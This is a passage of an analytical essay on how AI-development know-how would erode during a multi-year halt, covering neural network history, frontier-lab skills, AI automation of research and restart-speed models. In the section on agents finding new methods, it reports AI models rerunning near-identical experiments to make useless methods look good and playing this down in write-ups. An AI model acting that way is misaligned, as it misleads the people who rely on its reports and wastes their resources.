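The field then grew very fast. A meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, the 1986 one in Utah had 160, and the largest conferences of 1987 and 1988 had 1,500 and 2,200. A survey of 700 neural network researchers in 1990 found that three quarters had entered the field since 1984. About a third came from electrical engineering, and most of the rest came from physics and computer science. A few dozen people with a published method could evidently attract thousands of newcomers within three years, as long as neighbouring fields had people who knew the right mathematics and newcomers could start with an ordinary computer.

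### The second retreat

Neural networks had one solid commercial success in the 1990s, when Bell Labs used them in machines that read handwritten cheques, but most researchers moved on to other statistical methods, which were easier to train and analyse. In 2000 the organisers of the field's own main conference pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, as Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft recalled in 2003.

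By then researchers had a good deal of craft to lose. In 1998 Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller edited *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* because they thought most of the techniques that made networks work in practice were "hidden in people's heads" or in the back pages of conference papers. The book put into writing some of this tacit knowledge, which was much like that of the laser builders.

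A few groups kept the rest in use, chiefly Hinton's in Toronto, Yann LeCun's in New York, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano. LeCun had been a postdoc with Hinton, and Bengio had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a small programme on neural computation under Hinton, which gave LeCun, Bengio and others a regular reason to meet.

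Hinton also tried to write down what his students had learned. His 2010 guide to training one type of network explains that choosing the network's many numerical settings takes practical experience, which the Toronto group had acquired over several years and wanted to share. Even so, the skill spread mostly through the people who had it. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft on turning speech into text. Within months, according to an account that Haigh quotes, a professor and two graduate students had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

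### How much was hardware?

The decisive demonstration came in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a competition in which programs had to recognise the objects in photographs. Their network, AlexNet, got 15.3 percent of the test images wrong, against 26.2 percent for the next best entry. It was the same kind of network that LeCun had built at Bell Labs, but much larger. The team trained it for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games, using 1.2 million labelled photographs. Neither cards that fast nor a collection that large had existed in the 1990s.

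A later experiment suggests how much each ingredient contributed. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and his colleagues had described in 1989 for reading handwritten digits. Training had taken them three days, but his laptop did it in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster. He then used techniques invented since 1989 to cut the errors by about 60 percent, without making the network larger or giving it more data.

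Better methods helped a good deal even at the old scale, but computers had also improved by a factor of thousands. I would be surprised if skill alone explained the timing of the 2012 breakthrough.

Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, working independently of Toronto, used graphics cards to win a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. But like the Toronto group, it had worked on neural networks throughout the lean years, so its win does not show that newcomers could have done the same.

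Karpathy's project was also a small test of restarting work from documents. The original training images seemed to be lost, so he made substitutes from a similar collection, and he had to guess some details that the paper left out. His version still came close to the published error rate. But he was an expert in a thriving field, and the network was tiny by modern standards.

The rapid progress after 2012 looks like catch-up growth, as researchers suddenly began using hardware that had been improving for two decades. The number of researchers rose quickly too. Participation in large AI conferences grew almost fourfold between 2011 and 2019, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*.

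### Expert systems, which few people missed

The people who built expert systems practiced a craft called knowledge engineering. They interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what was wrong.

This skill was scarce even during the boom. The computer maker DEC had the most admired system, which began with 480 rules and worked out the parts needed for each customer's order. DEC said that this system and a related one saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Haigh notes that few other firms could afford that, partly because the shortage of specialists had driven up their wages.

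The specialist companies then closed, were sold or changed their business. Senator follows four of the best known and finds that none still exists. One, IntelliCorp, moved into a more general style of programming, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. Expert systems also disappeared from paper titles at the main American research conference, but they lasted longer in practice. At a sister conference for systems already in use, "expert" appeared in six of 30 titles in 1989 and four of 18 in 1996.

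The simplest parts of the technique survived as "business rules" in databases and other office software. Skill in interviewing specialists mattered less once programs could learn from data, and AI later progressed without reviving it. If the people who left had taken essential knowledge with them, someone would probably have had to rebuild it by now.

That judgement needs some caution, because people once said the same about neural networks. In 1983, a leading AI textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to make a random network learn had succeeded, but the field was reviving three years later.

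### A slump is not a ban

Training a neural network remained legal throughout both winters, and Hinton and the others could teach students, publish papers and run any experiment they could pay for. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict all three for research on better ways of training general-purpose systems, so a group like the one in Toronto might not be able to carry on. Renaming its work, which helped during the winters, would violate the treaty.

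The researchers who kept going also needed very little equipment. In the 1990s, a professor with a few students and a workstation could practise all the skills the field used, and two graphics cards were enough to produce the best result of 2012. Nobody can practise running tens of thousands of chips together with so little equipment.

In another respect, the winters were harder to recover from than a halt might be, because they followed years of disappointing results that gave sponsors and students reason to stay away even though the work was legal. A halt would stop a field that is succeeding, and people would go on using its products. Funding and applicants would probably be available when it ended, whereas neural network researchers had to spend years persuading others to reconsider the subject. But a halt would also leave useful skills unused. The winters mostly removed people from approaches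 that had stopped producing results, which is one reason the loss of expert-system skills did so little harm.

The people who kept working on neural networks through the AI winters may not have been typical either. *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence among Scientists in an Emerging Field*, based on a survey of more than 700 neural network researchers, found that early entrants cared significantly less than later ones about what the rest of the research community was doing. Most of today's AI researchers joined during a boom, so more of them may resemble the later entrants, who joined when the subject was already popular.

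## Where the know-how of current AI development is held

In the 1990s, a few university groups could preserve all the know-how for building neural networks. A halt now would interrupt work at companies that have thousands of staff, clusters of tens of thousands of chips, and AI systems that already write most of the code. Some of the know-how behind this work is in documents, some in software, and some only in people's heads. A growing part is in the AI models themselves, which was not true of any field discussed so far.

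### The skills behind a frontier model

To build a frontier model, developers first collect text and code, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. They then pre-train the model on thousands of chips, running it over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it learns to predict what comes next. Next, they use reinforcement learning: the model attempts maths problems, programming jobs and other tasks, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Throughout, developers have to choose which experiments are worth the computing time.

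Pre-training is the best documented of these. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3. The run took about two months on 992 chips, and hardware failures forced engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. When the model's error rose sharply, they went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate (how far each step of training changes the network) and resumed training.

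By 2024 Meta had automated much of this work in software. During 54 days of training the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times, but engineers had to make a major intervention only three times. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error, and described the change to the training algorithm that it credited for this.

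Some publications now record mistakes as well. In October 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, released a guide of more than 200 pages on training a small model. Its engineers had already trained the model on a trillion tokens when they noticed that it was doing worse than an older, smaller one had at the same stage, although nothing had crashed. They traced the problem to groups of chips that had started from identical random numbers instead of different ones, and they began the run again. In its January 2025 report on its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described two approaches that it had tried and dropped.

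Developers publish less about data. They usually announce how many tokens they used, but seldom where the text came from or how much came from each source. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also left out the model's size and training method. But unpublished knowledge is not necessarily tacit. The companies have their data-processing steps in code and their past results in databases, and a pause would not erase either.

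Anthropic's redactions to an outside assessment suggest that explicit knowledge makes up a good part of a leading company's advantage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few charts and paragraphs could help a rival, the knowledge in them is not tacit. However, Anthropic may have overestimated how much the redacted material would help rivals.

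Judgement is harder to write down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees' work changes with experience. Beginners fix faults that others have specified. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

Even experts can misjudge the cause of faults in a large training run. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team recalled several faults that had looked unrelated. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a rare error in a basic function for adding numbers. They found it because they kept investigating a fault that was rare enough to ignore. The fix is now in the code, but that persistence would be hard to teach in a manual.

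A rough sorting of the skills looks like this:

| Work | In documents | In software | Mostly in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Filtering methods; exact proportions inside companies | Programs that clean and mix text | Knowing which flaws will matter later |
| Pre-training | Settings, logs of failures | Monitoring and automatic restarts | Noticing a fault in a run that looks healthy |
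| Reinforcement learning | Main algorithms, a few failed attempts | Practice tasks and the programs that score them | Designing tasks that a model cannot cheat on |
| Choosing experiments | Results of earlier experiments | Automatic searches over settings | Deciding what deserves the next large budget |

The material listed in the middle columns would still be on the idle laboratory's servers after five years. It would probably be enough to repeat an old run, though outdated software would cause some trouble. The material in the right-hand column matters more for the next run.

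### How quickly rivals catch up

The time it takes to copy a technology is a useful test of how much of the know-how behind it is tacit. Countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb needed years, even with detailed documents. AI developers have usually copied existing systems faster than that.

| Original | Roughly matched by | Gap | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | A detailed paper |
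| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months | Results, almost nothing about the method |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Results and the general idea |

The gap shrank even as OpenAI published less, though the cases are not strictly comparable. Matching GPT-4 took far more computing power than matching GPT-3, which may have been the main obstacle for Meta. DeepSeek already had a strong pre-trained model and only had to add the new kind of reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o1 reason at length before answering. In a broader estimate from October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about three months behind the best models overall.

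xAI and DeepSeek started in the same month but hired researchers with different backgrounds. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team that included veterans of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Using one of the largest clusters in the world, xAI reached the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025, after 19 months. DeepSeek became a separate company in July 2023 and released R1 after 18 months. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody who worked on its second main model had come back from abroad. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

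The TEA laser builders of the 1970s needed contact with someone who had a working laser, but DeepSeek evidently did not need to hire people who had built a frontier model. However, the hedge fund that owned it had used machine learning for years and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's engineers could also read a large published literature and study competitors' models by using them.

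A developer can also transfer skill directly from a competitor's model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek tested this on its own models. It fine-tuned a medium-sized model on 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the help of its R1 model, and the fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 maths competition. The same starting model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The fine-tuned model gained much of R1's skill from the examples, without having to discover it by trial and error.

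In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American agencies help companies counter such copying. It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation, because they also published substantial methods of their own.

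Fast copying is encouraging for a restart in one respect. A working model can help train its replacement, so a laboratory that still has its old models could use them to train new ones. But a model trained only on another model's answers will seldom go far beyond it. Rivals in 2023 to 2025 were also in practice and could see from the leaders' work what was possible. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam called knowing that someone else has done a thing a huge "cheat". After a worldwide halt, developers would have this advantage only until they reached the old frontier.

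### A small group that moves around

In the same discussion, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how few people could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training, thought five to ten would be enough. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people about two years. His estimate is for a team with OpenAI's current code and machines, and presumably excludes the staff who keep those machines running. Even so, it shows how quickly a frontier task can become routine for a company that keeps training models.

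People with the scarcest skills change employers often. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the 14 people credited on Meta's first Llama paper, published in February 2023, still worked there. Several had gone to the French company Mistral, which two of them had helped found. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users in 2025, and the company then spent heavily to hire researchers from its rivals. Llama 3 had done well after some of the 14 had already left, so the departures may not explain Llama 4's poor reception.

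SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its new staff for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11 percent a year and OpenAI about 18 percent. After five years at those rates with no hiring, Anthropic would have 57 percent of its staff left and OpenAI 37 percent. These figures cover recent hires, who may be the most likely to leave, but they suggest that a laboratory could easily lose more people to resignation in five years than the one in six it would lose to retirement.

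In normal times, staff turnover probably spreads more know-how than it destroys. Newcomers overlap with the people they replace, and those who leave take what they know to another laboratory. As a result, several companies can now do most parts of the work, and a halt would have to disperse all of their teams before the know-how was lost. During a halt, however, few newcomers would arrive to learn from the people leaving, and most of those leaving would take jobs where they no longer trained frontier models.

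### What AI models can hold

A trained model's weights resemble tacit knowledge in that nobody can read most of what they contain, but a technician can copy them exactly. The skills stored in them are not lost through retirement or lack of practice, as a researcher's can be. If AI models can do the work of building AI, saved weights could preserve skills that no archive could before.

There is some evidence that AI models pick up knowledge experts have not written down. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) discusses a study of 5,000 customer service agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Performance improved by 34 percent among novices and less skilled workers, but hardly changed among the most experienced. The economists who ran the study think the assistant learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their habits. Customer service is very different from AI research,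 however, and provides thousands of recorded conversations for a model to learn from, whereas only a few people have ever made the largest decisions at an AI company.

AI systems already do much of the routine work. Their share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. At Anthropic it had passed 80 percent by May 2026. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

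That figure combines different kinds of human help, from approving a plan in one sentence to rewriting half the program. The difference matters for a restart because a few experts could give many one-sentence approvals.

OpenAI's figures are more informative because they separate the skills. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Agents therefore seem quite good at watching over a training run, which kept Meta's engineers busy in 2022. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also handled a whole stage of the work when it post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

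The companies disagree about how much AI speeds up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

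Google DeepMind's position had become less clear by late November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents there now control part of the computing budget and choose some of the experiments for the next Gemini model. Google has not said how much of the budget they control.

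### When agents have to find something new

Choosing experiments is the skill that a halt seems most likely to damage, so it matters whether AI models have it. Fist and colleagues call it "research taste" and find the evidence for it in models less clear than the evidence for software engineering ability. In one test they describe, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement on an open problem in AI safety, against 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The project had a score to maximise, which quickly showed whether an idea had worked.

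*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen the paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

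GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's result at first looked like 35 percent, but its technique made training much slower. Its small real gain apparently came from methods already available to it. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make a useless method look good, then played this down in their write-ups. Anyone relying on the models would have to know enough to check every result.

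The follow-up may matter even more for a restart. The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's full text. Like the laser builders, these models had help from a written account of the method, but none matched the inventors' result. A larger budget might have changed this, and one research problem is too few to establish a general limit.

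A Princeton evaluation project called CRUX found a similar division of labour. It gave agents two research questions whose answers human teams had not yet published, then asked those teams to judge the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the teams rejected both papers. A second model in a different setup failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the coauthors had recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the result harder to reinterpret. Researchers judging work on their own question might be strict with a competitor, but they also know best where a plausible answer goes wrong.

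AI models also have trouble learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, which suggested that models struggle to improve through experience. A person who rejoined a laboratory would improve over the first few months, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it further. Anything it learned about a troublesome computing cluster would therefore have to go into notes or code.

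### A small staff with its old models

If the laboratory's pause order ended after five years and only a tenth of its researchers came back, but all of its models still ran, it could probably repeat its last training run. Agents running on those models could update old code, watch the run and diagnose many of its faults. A few experts would have to check the work, because an agent that hid a failed experiment in its write-up could waste weeks of computing time.

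It is less clear how far AI could replace the missing people in new research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied ordinary software development and found that AI greatly increased the amount of code but had much less effect on finished, widely used software, because human steps held it up. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a high one would mean that either can easily replace the other. If AI and human effort have equal weight, the standard formula is

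Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In a model where a laboratory's output depends on AI effort and human effort, halving human effort cuts output to 61 percent of its level before the halt. Using ten times as much AI raises it only to 63 percent. With a tenth of the researchers, output would be about 13 percent of its earlier level however much AI the laboratory used.

This is probably too pessimistic for AI research. The example assumes equal weights, and the estimate comes from tools that mostly helped people with their existing tasks. An agent that takes over a whole stage, as Sol did with Luna, removes a human bottleneck. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its work, though these may well be the most important ones. Still, under the formula, extra computing power cannot make up for the last few scarce people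 if they hold the one skill that the models lack.

How much know-how a halt preserves depends on when it starts. A laboratory that stopped five years ago would have been left with models that could hardly write a program, while one that stopped now would have agents that can do most of the engineering, possibly including unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an analyst who says that AI companies have more powerful models than the ones they have released. If AI has become good at choosing experiments by the time a halt begins, losing human researchers would slow a restart much less.

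### If the halt restricts the models too

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, but other proposals focus more on AI that does AI research. Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and giving companies incentives to move people and chips to applications or safety work once they cross one. Engineers could then still use agents to build a medical product, for example, but might not be able to use them to improve a training method.

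A restriction that was lifted when the halt ended would do little harm to the know-how in the models. The weights would work as well as before if somebody had kept the software and hardware needed to run them. The restriction would affect the staff more, because they would have to do by hand the work they had been giving to agents. This might be slow and frustrating, but it would also keep them in practice.

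A government could also order companies to delete their strongest models, or keep the ban on using them for research after allowing new training. People restarting the work would then have to write and debug the code themselves, whereas AI produces three quarters of the code at Google today. They could still use the papers and old code, so they would not be starting from where the field was in 2020. But a plan that counted on old models to replace departed staff would fail, most severely at the laboratories that had relied most on AI.

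### Skills that may fade before any halt

Engineers who rely on AI may already be losing some of the skill needed for such a restart. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* cites a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found such growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they started using it. The study compared different periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who train frontier models.

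Juniors may never acquire the skill. Brookings cites payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 16 percent in relative terms, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady. Another study it cites found that companies adopting generative AI had sharply cut junior hiring, mostly by not filling entry-level jobs. Companies may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, such as higher interest rates, although these would not obviously affect only the firms that adopted AI.

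Frontier laboratories may be doing the same. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and the publication expected human internships there to be scarce. An intern may cost more than an AI agent, but an intern who spends a summer fixing a broken experiment also learns to recognise broken experiments. If AI companies stop training interns, they will start losing their next generation of researchers before any government orders a pause.

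*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?*, a 2026 MIT paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, presents a theoretical model of how relying on AI could erode shared knowledge. It assumes that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everybody knows. Accurate advice from AI gives them less reason to make the effort. Shared knowledge then shrinks, which makes learning less worthwhile for the next person, and below a certain threshold the decline reinforces itself. The remedy in the model starts with a temporary moratorium on AI agents so that people can rebuild what they know. The model has not been fitted to any laboratory, and shared knowledge would last longer if AI itself added enough to it.

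AI research may also give people more practice at judgement, the skill that matters most. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Someone who sees the results of five experiments a week instead of one could develop good judgement faster, even while forgetting how to write the code, provided they predict the results and think about why their predictions were wrong. This would not work if an agent also chose and summarised the experiments, as agents at Google DeepMind have begun to do for part of the work.

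The leading laboratories still have many people who learned to train models before AI could do much of the work for them. Most are young enough to be available after a five-year halt. If a halt began in the 2030s, laboratories might have far fewer such people to call back, and newer staff might never have trained a model without an AI agent's help.

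## How lost know-how changes the speed of a restart

When a halt ends, developers will probably have more chips than when it began and fewer people who know how to use them well. Whether AI then advances faster or slower than before depends on which change is larger, and on how far chips can make up for missing people.

### A search for catch-up growth

If catch-up growth is normal after an interruption, other technologies should provide examples. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress, taken from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. He was looking for a steady trend, then a pause with a cause outside the technology, then rapid growth back to the old trend.

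He found one partial match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. This is weak evidence about lost skill, because the engine makers had never stopped work and a small team could set a record once it had an engine.

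Some other graphs had the right shape, but their slowdowns had technical causes. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused because the next generation needed three changes at once, and particle accelerators slowed down whenever a design reached its limits. Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He could not find production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper to make.

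Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace, if governments ever lifted the ban. In his view, most temporary bans either continue or give way to stricter rules, and chips would improve more slowly if one of their main uses were illegal. A ban would also end the excitement that draws money and people into a field. Investors might come back quickly, but people who had changed careers would take longer to win back, and students would have chosen other subjects. Heninger called these explanations speculative, and he did not measure how long people take to return.

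Readers raised several objections. One reader cited the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited warship building. After they ended, the United States built 141 aircraft carriers in a few years, by that reader's count, and aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime. Heninger found signs of catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the others. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, and pointed out that a war with Japan would have led to heavy shipbuilding with or without a treaty.

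Another reader disputed Heninger's use of nuclear power. Heninger had noted that even enthusiasts for looser regulation hope only to return to the construction costs of the 1960s, about a tenth of today's, and don't expect the millionfold fall that extending the old trend would imply. The reader replied that reactor designs had kept improving while the workforce and suppliers disappeared, and that if the rules changed, the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt itself and then faster. A restart of AI could follow the same sequence if the missing people proved hard to replace.

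The rarity of examples is also only weak evidence that rapid catch-up would not happen. Governments seldom stop a technology completely and then let it resume without restrictions, so most of those several hundred graphs could not have shown catch-up growth after a ban. The survey is still a good reason not to assume rapid catch-up.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman listed what the answer depends on. He asked whether a laboratory that resumed would catch up or merely continue at its old rate, and thought the result would be somewhere in between. He also asked whether the restrictions would end suddenly or gradually, and how much worse it is to get two years of progress all at once than over two years. Finally, he asked about feedback. Progress brings in revenue, attracts researchers and keeps existing ones from quitting, so a laboratory that stops loses some of what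 it needs to resume.

### A small model of a restart

A simple formula can show how these influences might combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

v = Cᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ

Here v is the speed of research, C is compute and K is know-how. All three equal 1 when the halt begins. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to know-how. During a halt of t years, compute grows at rate g and know-how decays at rate d:

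C = e^(g × t) and K = e^(−d × t)

Suppose a is 0.5, which makes speed the square root of compute times know-how. If compute grows by 40 percent a year, g is about 0.34, and after five years compute is 5.38 times its old level. If d is 0.1, the field loses about 10 percent of its know-how a year and has 61 percent left after five years. Research restarts at √(5.38 × 0.61), or about 1.8 times its old speed. If d is 0.4, the field loses about 33 percent a year and has 13.5 percent left, and research restarts at about 0.85 times its old speed.

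| Know-how lost per year | Left after five years | Speed at restart (old speed = 1) | Years needed to make up the missed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 percent (d = 0.1) | 61 percent | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 18 percent (d = 0.2) | 37 percent | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 29 percent (d = 0.34) | 19 percent | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 33 percent (d = 0.4) | 13.5 percent | 0.85 | 5.6 |

The last column gives the time the field would need to get to the level it would have reached in five years without a halt. It assumes that compute keeps growing after the restart and, pessimistically, that the lost know-how never comes back. A world without a halt would have advanced further by then, so in this model a halt always leaves some delay, even if nobody forgets anything. The five-year delay shrinks if research restarts faster than its old speed, stays the same if it restarts at that speed, and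 grows if it restarts more slowly.

Research restarts at exactly its old speed when the two rates balance:

d = g × a / (1 − a)

When a is 0.5, this break-even rate equals the growth rate of compute, or a loss of about 29 percent of know-how a year. When a is 0.3, know-how matters more and the break-even rate falls to about 13 percent. The length of the halt makes no difference as long as both rates stay constant. But if most departures happen in the first year or two, a longer halt favours compute.

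Research could restart slower or faster than before the pause, depending on which measured rate of forgetting applies. If know-how were lost at 4 percent a month, the rate estimated for building Lockheed's airliner, research would restart at about 0.7 times its old speed. If it were lost at 16 percent a year, the rate found for suppliers' quality gains, research would restart at about 1.5 times its old speed.

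The growth of compute is just as uncertain. Forty percent a year is modest compared with recent years, but Heninger pointed out that a halt would reduce demand for chips. If compute grew by only 10 percent a year, a 10 percent yearly loss of know-how would cancel that growth.

### When chips cannot replace skill

In the formula, enough chips can make up for any shortage of know-how, which is probably too optimistic. If nobody on the staff can tell that a run is failing, a bigger cluster raises the cost of the failed run without fixing it.

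The software study in the previous section found that AI and human effort substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.25. If the same figure applied to compute and know-how, with equal weights, a field that lost 10 percent of its know-how a year would restart at 0.76 times its old speed instead of 1.8 times. At a loss of 33 percent a year, it would restart at 0.17 times its old speed. The break-even loss would fall from 29 percent a year to less than 5 percent. The speed of a restart therefore depends about as much on how well compute can replace know-how as on how quickly know-how is lost.

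In the extreme case, chips cannot replace skill at all, and research speed equals compute or know-how, whichever is smaller. After a five-year pause, research would restart at 61 percent of its old speed in the milder example and 13.5 percent in the harsher one, however many chips were available. If returning staff and new recruits could then increase know-how by 50 percent a year, they would need 1.2 years to regain the old speed in the milder example and 4.9 years in the harsher one. Catch-up growth could begin only after that.

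Chips would keep accumulating during the delay. If compute grew 40 percent a year, it would be 5.4 times its level at the start of the halt when the halt was lifted, and 28 times that level by the end of the harsher delay. If using it required a growing number of skilled people, developers would speed up only gradually. But if the obstacle was one missing piece of know-how, like the impurity in Fogbank, finding it could make all that compute useful within months, causing a later but larger burst of progress.

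Large training runs probably fall between these cases. AI Impacts notes that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the laboratory had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A developer with a hundred times its old compute would have two such tenfold steps to take, and at each one its staff would learn something they could not have learned from small models.

### A model without staff

Economists who study the pace of AI can reach quite different results by leaving people out. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can limit both the monthly danger of a catastrophe and the delay to AI development. In the paper's equation for capability research, speed depends on two things:

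speed = φ(F) × (compute used for capability research)^ε

F is the capability of the current AI models, and φ(F) is how productive they make research. In the main scenario ε is 0.5, and compute doubles every six months. There is no term for the number of researchers or their skill.

A laboratory that pauses therefore loses only time. After a year's pause it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it keeps using half, it makes up part of the lost time. Gan's equations imply that a year's pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress would delay the end of that period by only about five months.

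Adding know-how changes this less than one might expect. If the laboratory permanently lost a third of its know-how during the pause, and speed depended on know-how as in the square-root formula above, the delay would be about seven months. The laboratory would have to lose three quarters of its know-how to cancel one year's growth in compute. The scenario also starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, so human staff would matter less than they do now. Leaving staff out is reasonable for a short pause at that stage, but not for a five-year halt that begins earlier, with compute growing much more slowly.

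The paper does include one kind of forgetting. In some variants, knowledge about safety loses value as AI models become stronger, because what researchers learned from old models applies less well to new ones. The paper does not model the knowledge lost when people leave or stop practising.

Gan also finds that an early pause can reduce the danger even if nobody learns anything from it. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. Gan assumes that the danger of building a stronger model rises only in proportion to the speed of development, and acknowledges that the conclusion could change if the danger rises more steeply. A steeper rise would be more likely if a team had lost its experienced members, since it would be handling unfamiliar models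 with far more compute than it was used to.

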